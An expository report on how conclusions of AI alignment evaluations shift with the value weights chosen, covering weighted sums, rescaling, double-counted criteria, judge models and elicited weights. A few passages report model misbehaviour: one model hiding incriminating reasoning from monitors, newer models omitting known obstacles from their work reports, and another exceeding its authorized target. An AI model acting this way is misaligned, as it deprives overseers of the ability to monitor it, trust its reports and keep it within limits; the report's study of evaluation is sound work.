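# How sensitive AI evaluation conclusions are to the value weights chosen

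## What it means for an alignment verdict to depend on weights

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values, and an alignment evaluation tests how far a system does so. The evaluator, usually the company that built the system but sometimes an outside group, gives it many tasks and records behavior such as whether it helps with a dangerous request, refuses a harmless one, or stays within the permissions a user has granted. The evaluator then draws a conclusion, such as that the system is fit for release or better aligned than its predecessor. That conclusion depends on both the results and the weight given to each, meaning how much it counts, and people with different values can reasonably choose different weights. Sensitivity analysis, a family of methods from engineering, statistics and decision analysis, measures how much a conclusion changes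 when its inputs change. Applying it to the weights in an alignment evaluation helps separate conclusions that hold across a wide range of values from those that hold only for people with particular priorities.

### What an evaluation produces

Some of the results are scores on a criterion that the evaluation measures, such as harm avoidance or usefulness, and others are ratings by people. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes judging an item against a rubric, as a teacher marks an essay, from judging it by preference, as when a rater picks the better of two AI responses. A rubric shifts part of the value judgment from the rater to the rubric's author.

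For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. An example question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and an example request for help trafficking children marked 100. Between those points, raters followed their own values. The 15,000 ratings varied most on prompts of middling to high harm. Giving such a prompt a single harmfulness score requires combining 100 people's ratings.

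Weights are also needed when a verdict combines several criteria. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compared it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. It also handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones, and because both results improved, they don't need to be weighed against each other. But Astra was harder to monitor, because it was better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI judged Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and reported monitorability as a separate item. A reader who thinks that being easy to monitor is part of being aligned must decide how much the loss counts against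 the gains before accepting or rejecting that verdict.

The next release brought a similar case. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists highlights from OpenAI's own safety report, which found that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Whether the new models count as equally aligned or less aligned depends on how much weight the evaluator gives to candour about those obstacles.

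### Aligned to whom, and by what standard

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is a "relational and evaluative judgment" rather than a property like weight or speed. The judgment depends on whose values come first, how trade-offs are made and how degrees of alignment are measured. He uses a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. An AI system has many principals, including developers, users, regulators, and people who never touch the system but live with its effects. Their goals conflict, so a system can be well aligned relative to one principal and badly aligned relative to another. His running example is predictive policing, where a model that learns from past arrests sends police back to the neighbourhoods they already patrol most, and the residents there have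 the least power to correct it.

An earlier essay, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (Miller, 2022), describes a hypothetical household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot cannot please all five all the time. Several readers replied that this matters less than it seems because nearly everyone shares some goals, such as saving a person dying of cancer and avoiding an AI that tortures everyone to death. Miller answered that people rarely agree once an issue becomes political. Another reader asked whether everyone's values, including small children's, should have equal weight.

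Both sides can be right about different verdicts. If every member of the household prefers robot X to robot Y, X ranks higher whatever weight each member gets. If the teenager prefers Y and the parents prefer X, the verdict depends on the weights. This is compatible with LaCroix's argument that alignment is relative to principals and standards, because once those are fixed, how well a system meets the standard is a factual question. Some verdicts may also be the same under every standard that anyone seriously proposes.

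### Weights, the weight space and three kinds of verdict

The simplest way to make these dependencies visible is to write the weights down. Take an evaluation with *n* criteria and give the system a score on each, s₁ to sₙ, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. A weight vector w = (w₁, …, wₙ) is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and express how much each criterion counts. The weighted sum is

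S(w) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

This rule lets a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another, and the weights set the rate of exchange. If harm avoidance has weight 0.4 and usefulness 0.2, a system needs two extra points on usefulness to make up for each point it loses on harm avoidance.

The weight space is the set of all possible weight vectors. With three criteria, it is a triangle. At each corner one criterion has all the weight, along each edge one criterion has none, and at the centre all three have equal weight. Most people would reject some of the triangle as unreasonable, since few would judge an assistant on usefulness alone. The part they accept for the question at hand is the set of admissible weights.

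A verdict is the conclusion someone draws from the scores. It can be a comparison of two systems, a ranking of several, or a pass, when S(w) reaches some threshold. These kinds are easy to confuse. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which is a claim to first place in a ranking. Mowshowitz wrote that the same model seemed to him "pretty misaligned", which reads more like a failed threshold. Both statements can be true, because the top-ranked model can still fall short of a critic's threshold. A verdict is robust if it stays the same for every admissible weight vector.

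A hypothetical evaluation scores three assistants, A, B and C, on harm avoidance, usefulness and even treatment of different groups of users, with a pass mark of 0.75.

| Assistant | Harm avoidance | Usefulness | Even treatment | S(w), equal weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.783 | pass |
| B | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.770 | pass |
| C | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.633 | fail |

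With equal weights the ranking is A, B, C, and A is better aligned than B by 0.013. If usefulness instead counts for 0.6 and the other two criteria for 0.2 each, A falls to 0.710 and fails, B rises to 0.822 and takes first place, and C is still last. The assistants are the same in both cases, but A leads B by 0.20 on harm avoidance and by 0.14 on even treatment and trails it by 0.30 on usefulness, so which of them ranks higher depends on the weights.

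### Weights on criteria and weights on people

The weights in the example apply to criteria, but weights can also apply to people. If several groups rate a system's harm avoidance, the single number in the table is already a weighted average of their ratings. A full evaluation may therefore use two sets of weights, one to combine the groups' ratings on each criterion and another to combine the criteria. These are separate choices, since someone may be sure that harm avoidance should count double but have no idea whose view of harm to use.

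Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, make a related distinction between what a model should do with human disagreement and whose judgments define success. For the second, they write a population's answers as a weighted sum over groups, with each group weighted by its share of the population. These weights are matters of fact once the population is chosen, but choosing the population is a value judgment, as is deciding that a small group that bears most of the harm should count for more than its share.

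Wu and Bodhwani also show that an average over people can hide large errors. In their example, two groups of equal size answer a question with two possible answers. The first answer is preferred by 80% of people in one group and 20% in the other. A model meant to reproduce these opinions gets them backwards, predicting 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Over the whole population, both the people and the model average 50%, so they match perfectly even though the model is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. They offer this as a mathematical possibility, not as a finding about any real model. The perfect match also depends on the weights being exactly equal. If the first group has a weight of 0.7 and the second 0.3, the average is 62% for the people and 38% for the model, which exposes the error.

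In practice, ratings vary with who gives them. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of toxic behaviour online tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to rate them as less harmful. These effects are modest, as the raters' traits alone explained about 2% of the variance in ratings, and about 7% once the analysis allowed the traits to interact, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. A different panel would probably change the ratings of some borderline prompts but not those of the clear cases.

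### Disagreement about values and error in measurement

Two raters may give different scores because they care about different things or because one of them misread the prompt. Reweighting is a sensible response when they care about different things, but it doesn't remove an error caused by misreading the prompt. Fixing that error takes better data.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out the distinction formally. They begin with a model in which each item *j* has one true label, μⱼ, and a rater's answer is that truth plus an error. The error has three parts: the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater, and passing influences such as fatigue. For subjective tasks they then let the truth itself differ between raters,

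μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ,

where δᵢⱼ is a stable difference in how rater *i* interprets or evaluates item *j*. Two people who consistently draw the line in different places on whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive differ in δ. A rater who thinks sarcasm offensive but keeps failing to notice it is making an error by his own standard. Weights on people are meant to deal with δ.

Telling the two apart in practice is harder. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four people had labelled 500 sentence pairs by whether one sentence followed from the other, and had explained their labels. Two months later, the same four people judged the pooled labels and explanations blind. When an error meant a label that its own author later rejected, nearly all the structured variation was between raters (a standard deviation of 1.19, against 0.05 between items). When an error meant a departure from the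 consensus, items varied more than raters (0.74 against 0.30). The balance therefore depends partly on what counts as an error. Chew and colleagues conclude that this task is closer to the case of several individual truths, but they warn that a shared shortcut or shared training can produce the same pattern. Because the study used four raters and a task about inference, it is better evidence for the method than for any claim about moral disagreement.

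Other evidence points the same way but has similar gaps. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement persisted as more ratings were collected. Random noise therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a stable bias would also persist. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, in a dataset where raters had highlighted the words behind their decisions. Most pairs of raters who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. Those raters evidently read the post the same way but drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places, which carelessness does not easily explain. A comparison of the full distributions of overlap found no statistically significant difference, so the case rests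 mainly on these pairs.

LaCroix has a deeper worry, which is that every score is a proxy for what people really want. Measuring the gap between the two would require a formal statement of the real objective, which nobody has. He concludes that degrees of misalignment are impossible in principle to measure for sufficiently complex objectives. This seems too strong as a general rule. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, which is informative even if no one can fully specify what users want. But the worry does limit sensitivity analysis, because a verdict may survive every change of weights and still be wrong if the scores measured the wrong thing.

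Error in the scores is a different problem from the choice of weights, as the three assistants show. Suppose each score in the table were the share of 400 independent test prompts that an assistant handled acceptably. The standard error of A's lead over B at equal weights would then be about 0.016, which is larger than the lead itself, so the test could not separate them. With 40,000 prompts per score, the standard error would drop to 0.0016 and A's lead would be beyond serious doubt. Yet someone who gives usefulness a weight of 0.6 would still put B first, and no further testing would change that. To keep the two problems separate, this report treats the scores of A, B and C as exact from here on.

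Designers of real benchmarks face the same problem. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which ranks language models by a composite score, acknowledges that four constants in its formula "were set by judgement" and that readers may fairly ask how much of the ranking follows from them. Readers can likewise ask how much of the verdict "A is better aligned than B" depends on the two assistants themselves and how much on the choice of weights.

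## How weights enter an evaluation, openly and unnoticed

Any evaluation that ends in a single score gives each criterion some weight, whether or not the evaluator chose that weight. Some evaluators state their weights in a formula. Weights also come from the number of test items on each topic, overlap between criteria, how the evaluator rescales scores, and AI models that do the grading.

### Weights stated in a formula

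*StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, combines three component scores, with weights of 0.7 for business results, 0.2 for reliability and 0.1 for continuity. Its designers acknowledge that these numbers "encode a judgment about what matters in store operation". Because the composite is a weighted sum, anyone who has the component scores can rank the agents again using their own weights. Pass rates are harder to redo because the pass marks were calibrated for the original weights, and a mark that is demanding under one set of weights may be easy under another. For this reason, the designers did not recompute pass rates when they tried other weights.

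Printed weights can also differ from the ones in use. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through interactive behavioural experiments, scores them on three levels weighted 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50. Two of its tasks have no second level, so *CogArena* divides the missing 0.35 between the other two levels in proportion to their weights, which become 0.15/0.65 ≈ 0.23 and 0.50/0.65 ≈ 0.77. The third level therefore makes up half of the score on most tasks and over three-quarters on these two. This is a sensible way to fill the gap, but a reader who sees only the three printed weights would not know about it. Other evaluators never fix the weights. One index of AI companies' safety practices, for example, leaves them to each reviewer's discretion.

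### The number of test items

Many evaluations report the share of all test items that a system handled acceptably. If criterion *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* items, that share is

S = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + …) / N,

so each criterion has weight *n*ₖ/*N*. Suppose the test of assistants A, B and C has 1,000 prompts, 600 on usefulness and 200 each on harm avoidance and even treatment. Usefulness then counts for 0.6 and the other two criteria for 0.2 each. Under those weights, as the earlier calculation showed, B takes first place and A fails. Nobody need have thought usefulness three times as important as harm avoidance. Usefulness prompts may just have been easier to write. The make-up of a rater panel has the same effect on the weights given to people, because a group that supplies more of the raters has more influence on the average.

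An evaluator can write the same number of prompts for each topic. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) uses 80 for each of five harmful topics. This avoids weighting topics by accident through uneven prompt counts, but treating the five as equally important is still a choice of weights.

The number of tests for an ability also affects that ability's weight. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes a composite score for capability, not safety. The score gives half its weight to general abilities and half to tests specific to the risk under study, with every benchmark weighted equally within each half. The stated aim is balance across abilities, but the general half contains three coding benchmarks and only one for instruction following, so coding counts three times as much.

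Sometimes the weights change from one case to the next. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, studied how AI models grade travel plans for groups. One of their grading methods was a checklist that included, for each traveller, three 2.5-point items on firm requirements such as a dietary restriction. Those items total 15 points for two travellers and 60 for eight. Unless the rest of the checklist grows as fast, correct prices and a workable timetable count for less in a large group.

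### Criteria that count one thing twice

Suppose the evaluator of A, B and C adds a fourth criterion, task completion, and each assistant scores the same on it as on usefulness. Equal weights are now 0.25 each, but usefulness in effect has a weight of 0.5. A drops to 0.74 and fails, and B leads with 0.80, even though the evaluator has learned nothing new about either assistant.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found this problem in a public leaderboard that averaged six benchmarks over 4,576 language models. Two of the six, a reasoning test called BBH and a knowledge test called MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Weighting all six equally therefore came close to counting one ability twice. Removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leading model to fourth. Nine of the top ten stayed there, but 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

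To measure overlap across a whole set of scores, they use a quantity called effective dimensionality. It divides the differences between models into uncorrelated patterns, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and computes

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If a single pattern accounts for all the variation, ED is 1, and if six patterns share it equally, ED is 6. The six-benchmark leaderboard has an ED of 1.7. A benchmark's category labels are a poor guide to its ED. MMLU-Pro has 14 subject categories, from biology to economics, but an ED of only 1.1. A test of how well models call software functions has 20 categories that fall into seven groups.

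However, a high correlation does not always justify cutting a weight. Two tests that rank the present set of models alike may not do so for another set. In the full leaderboard, scores on a mathematics test and a multi-step reasoning test had a correlation of about 0.5, but among 188 better-known models the correlation was −0.64. Weights also reflect values, so someone who cares about both harm avoidance and even treatment could still want both to count in full, even if the two happened to improve together in today's assistants.

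Some designers disclose the double counting. Pal combines four measures into a safety score and warns that the score counts the attack success rate twice, because another of the four measures correlates with that rate at 0.996. Pal therefore offers the score only as a description.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose a general remedy. The designer first decides how similar the tasks are and places each one as a point in a space, with similar tasks close together. A weighting rule should then meet several conditions:

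- Every task gets some weight.
- Tasks in symmetrical positions get equal weight.
- Near-copies get nearly equal weights.
- A small change to the tasks changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of a task leaves the weights of distant tasks almost unchanged.

A method called local voting meets these conditions. Each task is surrounded by a ball of radius *r*, and every location inside the balls is a voter. Each voter splits one vote equally among the tasks within distance *r*, and a task's weight is its share of all the votes. A task whose ball overlaps no other keeps all the votes in it, while two near-copies have almost the same ball and so split its votes. If the four criteria above are placed so that only usefulness and task completion are close, those two get about 1/6 each and the others about 1/3 each, which restores the original equal weighting and A's narrow lead.

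Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that the method meets their conditions in ordinary Euclidean space, but they leave the measure of similarity to the designer. If the radius is so small that no balls overlap, or so large that they nearly coincide, all tasks again get about the same weight. The method therefore replaces a direct choice of weights with a choice about which tasks are alike. That choice may be easier to defend, but people can disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about weights.

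Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tried a related rule on real data: 148 benchmarks whose scores AI developers had reported for 354 model configurations. They measured similarity by comparing written descriptions of the benchmarks and gave less weight to benchmarks that resembled many others. When they listed some benchmarks several times with identical scores, models moved an average of 1.95 places under equal weighting and 0.63 under their rule. Both shifts are small in a list of 354, though two places can matter at the top.

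Developers had filled in only about 10% of the table, and a model that reported only one of several copies of a benchmark received only part of the weight meant for the whole group. The rule could then do worse than equal weighting. Lin and Lin corrected this by calculating the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it reported. Their rule predicted models' rankings on unseen benchmarks about as well as equal weighting did, so its advantage is resistance to padding, not accuracy. Because it relies on descriptions of the benchmarks, it could also treat biology and economics tests as distinct even where, as Sha and Zhao found, models' scores on them provide nearly the same information.

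### Rescaled scores

Evaluators often put scores on a common scale before averaging them. They have to do something of the kind when one score is in dollars and another in percentages. A common method is min-max scaling, which gives the lowest-scoring system on each criterion 0, the highest 1 and the rest a proportional place between them:

s′ = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Dividing by the range changes the weights. A gain of 0.01 in the raw score moves the rescaled score by 0.01 divided by the range, so a criterion on which the systems barely differ gets a large multiplier. With equal weights on the rescaled scores, the implied weight on each raw score is proportional to 1/range. For A, B and C this gives:

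| Criterion | Lowest and highest score | Range | Implied weight on raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoidance | 0.70 and 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Usefulness | 0.55 and 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Even treatment | 0.65 and 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

An evaluator who thinks the three criteria count equally has actually given almost half the weight to even treatment and about a fifth to usefulness. Under these implied weights, A scores 0.802 and B scores 0.737. A's lead grows from 0.013 to 0.065, which makes a close contest look like a clear win.

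Assistant C scores lowest on all three criteria, so it sets the low end of every range even though it is never in contention. Suppose the evaluator had instead tested another weak assistant, D, which matches C on usefulness but scores 0.20 on both harm avoidance and even treatment. The ranges would be 0.75, 0.35 and 0.60, and the implied weights about 0.23, 0.49 and 0.28. B would then lead A by 0.061, so replacing one assistant that nobody would choose with another would reverse the ranking of A and B.

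Rescaling also makes a fixed pass mark meaningless, because a rescaled score measures only a system's position among those tested. With C in the pool, the average rescaled scores are 0.71 for A, 0.42 for B and 0 for C. None reaches the pass mark of 0.75, although A and B both pass on the raw scores.

The Shanghai AI Lab composite uses min-max scaling, so a percentage point on a benchmark counts for more when the models' scores are closer together. The models ranged from 73.0% to 92.2% on an instruction-following benchmark and from 6.7% to 86.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems. One point on instruction following therefore moves the composite about four times as much as one point on mathematics. Without two small models, Qwen-2.5-7b and Llama-3.1-8b, the ratio would have been nearly six. An evaluator can remove this dependence on the pool of models by fixing the ends of each scale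 in advance, for instance at the worst tolerable and best achievable levels. Those end points still determine how much a point on one criterion counts relative to another, but the evaluator chooses them deliberately.

### Judge models that weigh people's interests

Many evaluations now use a judge model, a language model that grades the output of other AI systems. If an output affects several people, the judge must estimate how well it serves each of them and decide how much weight to give each person. When the judge returns only one number, nobody can see those weights.

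Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, tested how steady that decision is. They built 60 travel plans from five real requests, for groups of two, three, five and eight people and at three levels of quality. For each plan they made 55 variants that kept the itinerary, the prices and how well it met each traveller's needs. The variants changed only the presentation, such as the order in which the plan discussed the travellers or where it mentioned someone's unmet need. Three judge models scored every variant from 1 to 10 and scored each original five times.

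A consistent judge would give all variants of a plan the same score. In one case, the score given by Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, rose from 3.5 to 5.5 when only the order in which the plan discussed three travellers changed. That judge gave identical scores to identical inputs, so scoring the same text repeatedly would not have revealed the inconsistency. For medium- and high-quality plans, the variance of scores across variants, averaged over the three judges, rose from 0.59 for two travellers to 1.28 for five, and fell to 1.10 for eight. For low-quality plans, the variance shrank as groups grew, probably because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale.

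These figures reflect instability in both the weights and the estimates of how satisfied each traveller would be. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Flash to state a weight and a satisfaction score for every traveller, and computed the final score as the weighted sum. They then measured how far each variant's score moved because its weights differed from the average weights for that plan. The table gives these shifts as a percentage of the typical standard deviation of the final score across variants of one plan.

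| Travellers | Variation in a weight, relative to its mean | Average shift | 95th-percentile shift | Range of shifts | Share of score variance due to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 2.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 9.4% | 27.9% | 51.4% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 10.7% | 37.7% | 61.4% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 10.6% | 14.4% | 37.9% | 81.2% | 5.3% |

Drifting weights thus explain at most 7.4% of the variance, so most of the instability must come from other sources, such as the satisfaction estimates. The occasional large shift is still a concern because it could reverse the order of two plans with similar scores. The table covers only one judge, and the weights a model outputs on request may differ from those implicit in an overall grade.

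A short derivation shows when drift matters. Let *w*ᵢ be the intended weight on person *i* and *u*ᵢ that person's true satisfaction. The judge uses a weight that is off by ηᵢ and a satisfaction estimate that is off by δᵢ, and adds some leftover noise ε:

R = Σ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε.

If the errors average zero, the three kinds are independent of one another and the δᵢ are independent across people, the variance of the score is

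Var(R) = Σ wᵢ²Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σ ηᵢuᵢ) + Σ Var(ηᵢ)Var(δᵢ) + Var(ε).

The terms are, in order, the error in estimating satisfaction, the drift in the weights, the interaction between the two, and the noise. Because the weights always sum to 1, the drifts ηᵢ sum to 0. If everyone's satisfaction is 7, then Σ ηᵢuᵢ = 7 × Σ ηᵢ = 0, so the drift term is 0 no matter how unstable the weights are. Likewise, an assistant that scored 0.8 on all three criteria would score 0.8 under every weight vector.

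When satisfaction differs, and the drift is equally large for everyone, the term becomes

n²/(n − 1) × Var(η) × Var(u),

where Var(u) is the variance of satisfaction across the *n* people. Larger groups do not automatically make this worse. Each weight is smaller in a larger group, and if drift shrinks in proportion, the term falls as *n* rises. The relative drift in the table roughly doubled between two travellers and eight, which is not enough to offset that fall, so the larger shifts probably also reflect plans that served members of big groups more unequally.

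In one case from the study, a judge rated five travellers' satisfaction with a plan at 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6. The judge's average weights across the variants gave the plan a score of about 4.4, while equal weights would have given 5.0. In one variant, the judge raised the weights of the two unhappy travellers to 0.30 each, and the score fell to 3.7. The researchers had designed the plan to be high-quality and to serve everyone in a balanced way, so the ratings of 1 and 2 suggest that the satisfaction estimates were unreliable too. The independence assumption may also fail here, because a wording that makes someone seem neglected could both lower that person's satisfaction estimate and raise their weight.

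Zheng and colleagues recommend fixing the weights before the judge sees any plan. Their formula gives more weight to people whose requirements are harder to meet. In their example, a plan that satisfies three travellers at 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80 scores 0.72 under equal weights and 0.55 under theirs, because the least satisfied traveller gets two-thirds of the weight. A model trained with their method produced fairer and more useful plans than models trained on other judges' scores. But the method also changed how satisfaction was estimated, so the gain can't be credited to the weights alone. Fixing the weights stops the drift, though giving more weight to people whose requirements are harder to meet is still a value judgment that others may reject.

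Averaging many calls to a judge does not solve this either, because it removes random drift but leaves the judge's average weights, which perhaps nobody chose. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) gives some evidence of how training shapes such priorities. It compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, from before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Each version ranked five groups (shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability) in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs, with 50 rankings per decision.

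Before this training, the model ranked shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. Afterwards it ranked them first 28% and 42% of the time. Park converted the rankings to weights by giving 5 points for first place down to 1 for last and dividing by 15, the total. He measured imbalance as the sum of the absolute differences between these weights and equal weights of 0.2. Imbalance barely changed, from 0.316 to 0.300, so the training had changed which groups the model favoured much more than how strongly it favoured them. Both versions were far from even-handed, since a model that gave the same ranking every time would score only 0.4 under this conversion.

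Park studied one small model and asked it to rank groups, not to grade other systems' outputs. The comparison also can't separate the effects of values training from those of instruction-following training. Still, a developer who replaces or updates a judge model may change whose interests count in the evaluation without changing the grading instructions.

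## Which weights count as reasonable

An evaluator who gives usefulness a weight of 0.30 can rarely justify that number over 0.32, but can easily rule out 0.95. A sensitivity test only requires the evaluator to rule out unreasonable weights and then check whether the conclusion changes anywhere among those that remain.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, define the set of reasonable weights by linear inequalities, such as a minimum weight for each criterion, and accept only robust winners. *As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) calls a preference "necessary" if it holds throughout the set and "possible" if it holds somewhere in it. Shrinking the set never removes a system's robust win and may create one. An evaluator who wants a firm verdict can therefore remove weights until one appears, though a critic can undo it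 by adding enough weights.

If nobody specifies which weights are reasonable, the judge may apply its own. Pan and colleagues gave the language model GPT-6.1-sol a list of criteria with no rule for trading them off. In 400 trials where each of two responses was better on at least one criterion, the model still named a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those it gave no trade-off to justify the choice.

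Evaluators can also be vague about which weights are reasonable. The *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), which rates language models for financial work, reports a pattern that is "robust to any reasonable weight choice", on the grounds that the gap between the strongest models and the open-weights baseline is too large to reverse. This may well be right, but readers can't check it without knowing which weights count as reasonable.

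A very wide set of weights can make a ranking look less stable than it is under the weights people would choose. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) tested a ranking of countries under random weights, assuming no information about how much each criterion should count. Most countries were unlikely to keep their published place, so the study concludes that the ranking is not robust. That conclusion is fair if nothing is known about the weights, but people who agree on even a rough order of priorities might still find much of the ranking stable.

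For assistants A and B, the choice of set can produce almost any answer. (C doesn't matter here, because A beats it on every criterion.) With weights *h* on harm avoidance, *u* on usefulness and *e* on even treatment, A's lead over B is

0.20h − 0.30u + 0.14e.

The table shows how much of each set makes that lead positive, counting every part of the set equally, which is a further choice.

| Admissible weights | Share in which A beats B |
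|---|---|
| All weights | 59.1% |
| Harm avoidance counts at least as much as usefulness | 94.7% |
| Usefulness counts at least as much as harm avoidance | 23.4% |
| Harm avoidance first, then even treatment, then usefulness | 100% |
| Usefulness counts at least as much as each of the others | 0.8% |
| Within 0.10 of (h, u, e) = (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 100% |
| Within 0.10 of (h, u, e) = (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | 0% |

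### A band around a default

The last two rows come from the simplest method, which starts from default weights and lets each one move by a fixed amount. Suppose one evaluator's defaults favour harm avoidance, another's favour usefulness, and both let every weight move by 0.10 in either direction. One finds that A always wins, and the other finds that B does. Both can truthfully report a robust verdict, even though they disagree about the default weights and neither has tested that choice.

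Starting from equal weights doesn't solve this, because A's lead there holds only if no weight moves by more than about 0.026. A is therefore a robust winner if weights can vary by 0.02 but not if they can vary by 0.05, and it is hard to see what general principle would favour one range over the other.

A supplement to the British Treasury's guidance on public spending, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), has a similar example. Four criteria start with weights of 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, and the top two options score 85 and 78.5. Changing the weights to 20%, 60%, 10% and 10% gives them 82.5 and 83, so they swap places. The original winner is robust only if a ten-point change in one weight falls outside the band of reasonable weights.

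Pan and colleagues tested the effect of restricting weights to a band, using data in which people had compared AI systems on four criteria and also named an overall winner. Dominance alone settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Restricting each weight to between 0.20 and 0.40 raised this to 80.5%. Where people had named a winner, the newly settled verdicts differed from their choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts based on dominance.

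A band can also favor one criterion. In a second version, Pan and colleagues lowered every minimum to 0.10 and allowed the criterion covering trust, ethics and safety to reach 0.55, while keeping the others at or below 0.40. At 0.55, safety outweighs the other three criteria combined. In 238 comparisons, a response that was better on those three but worse on safety won under the first band but not under the second. Someone who thinks safety deserves special protection will find the second band more reasonable, but someone who thinks AI systems are already too cautious probably won't.

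### An agreed order of importance

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on how to rank the values. If harm avoidance must count at least as much as usefulness, A wins under 94.7% of the remaining weights. If the full order is harm avoidance, then even treatment, then usefulness, A always wins, by a margin that ranges from 0.013 at equal weights to 0.20 when harm avoidance has all the weight. A also wins whenever usefulness ranks last, regardless of the order of the other two.

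A full ranking of three criteria by importance rules out five-sixths of the weight space, and a full ranking of five leaves only 1/120 of it. A ranking seems like a modest assumption because it contains no numbers, so a committee that agrees on one probably doesn't realise how much it has narrowed the weights.

Some methods then turn the order into exact weights. One formula, which appears in *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024), gives the criterion ranked *l* out of *L* the weight

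w = (1/l + 1/(l + 1) + … + 1/L) / L.

For three criteria, the weights are about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, which is the central point of the region that the order allows. Using only this point can hide different results elsewhere in the region. If harm avoidance ranks first, usefulness second and even treatment third, these weights put A ahead by 0.054. But B wins under 15.8% of the weights that fit the same order, and people who agreed to the order did not agree to ignore those weights.

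### Weights elicited from people

A ranking such as "harm avoidance matters more than usefulness" is also incomplete until someone says how much of each is at stake. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* warns that asking people how important each criterion sounds is "not a valid approach". The Treasury supplement explains why, using the example of buying a family car. Most buyers would call safety very important, but it should have little weight in the choice if all the cars on offer are about equally safe.

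Both guides recommend swing weighting, in which people value a move from the worst level to the best on each criterion. It works as follows for the three assistants:

1. The evaluator describes an imaginary assistant with the lowest score on every criterion: 0.70 on harm avoidance, 0.55 on usefulness and 0.65 on even treatment.
2. The participant chooses the one criterion they would most like to raise to its best level. Suppose they choose harm avoidance, from 0.70 to 0.95. This swing gets 100 points.
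3. The participant rates the other swings against it. Suppose raising usefulness to 0.90 gets 70 points and raising even treatment to 0.80 gets 30.
4. The evaluator divides by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15.

These weights apply to min-max scaled scores. On the raw scores they become 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and A leads B by 0.06.

Swing weights are only valid for the ranges people had in mind when they gave them. If the evaluator keeps these weights but replaces C with the rescaling example's assistant D, which scores only 0.20 on harm avoidance, B takes the lead by 0.07 on the raw scale. A participant asked again would presumably give far more points to a harm avoidance swing from 0.20 to 0.95. In experiments, people adjust their swing weights when the range changes, but by less than they should.

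The weights people give also depend on how the criteria are divided. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* models people as starting from equal weights for the criteria in front of them and then adjusting too little. If the evaluator replaced "usefulness" with accuracy, speed and clarity, all five criteria would start at 0.2, so usefulness as a whole would start at 0.6, where B wins easily. The procedure for eliciting weights also affects them. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* compared swing weighting, which starts from a high number, with a method that starts from a low one. Students choosing a mode of transport gave the least important criteria lower weights under the method that started low.

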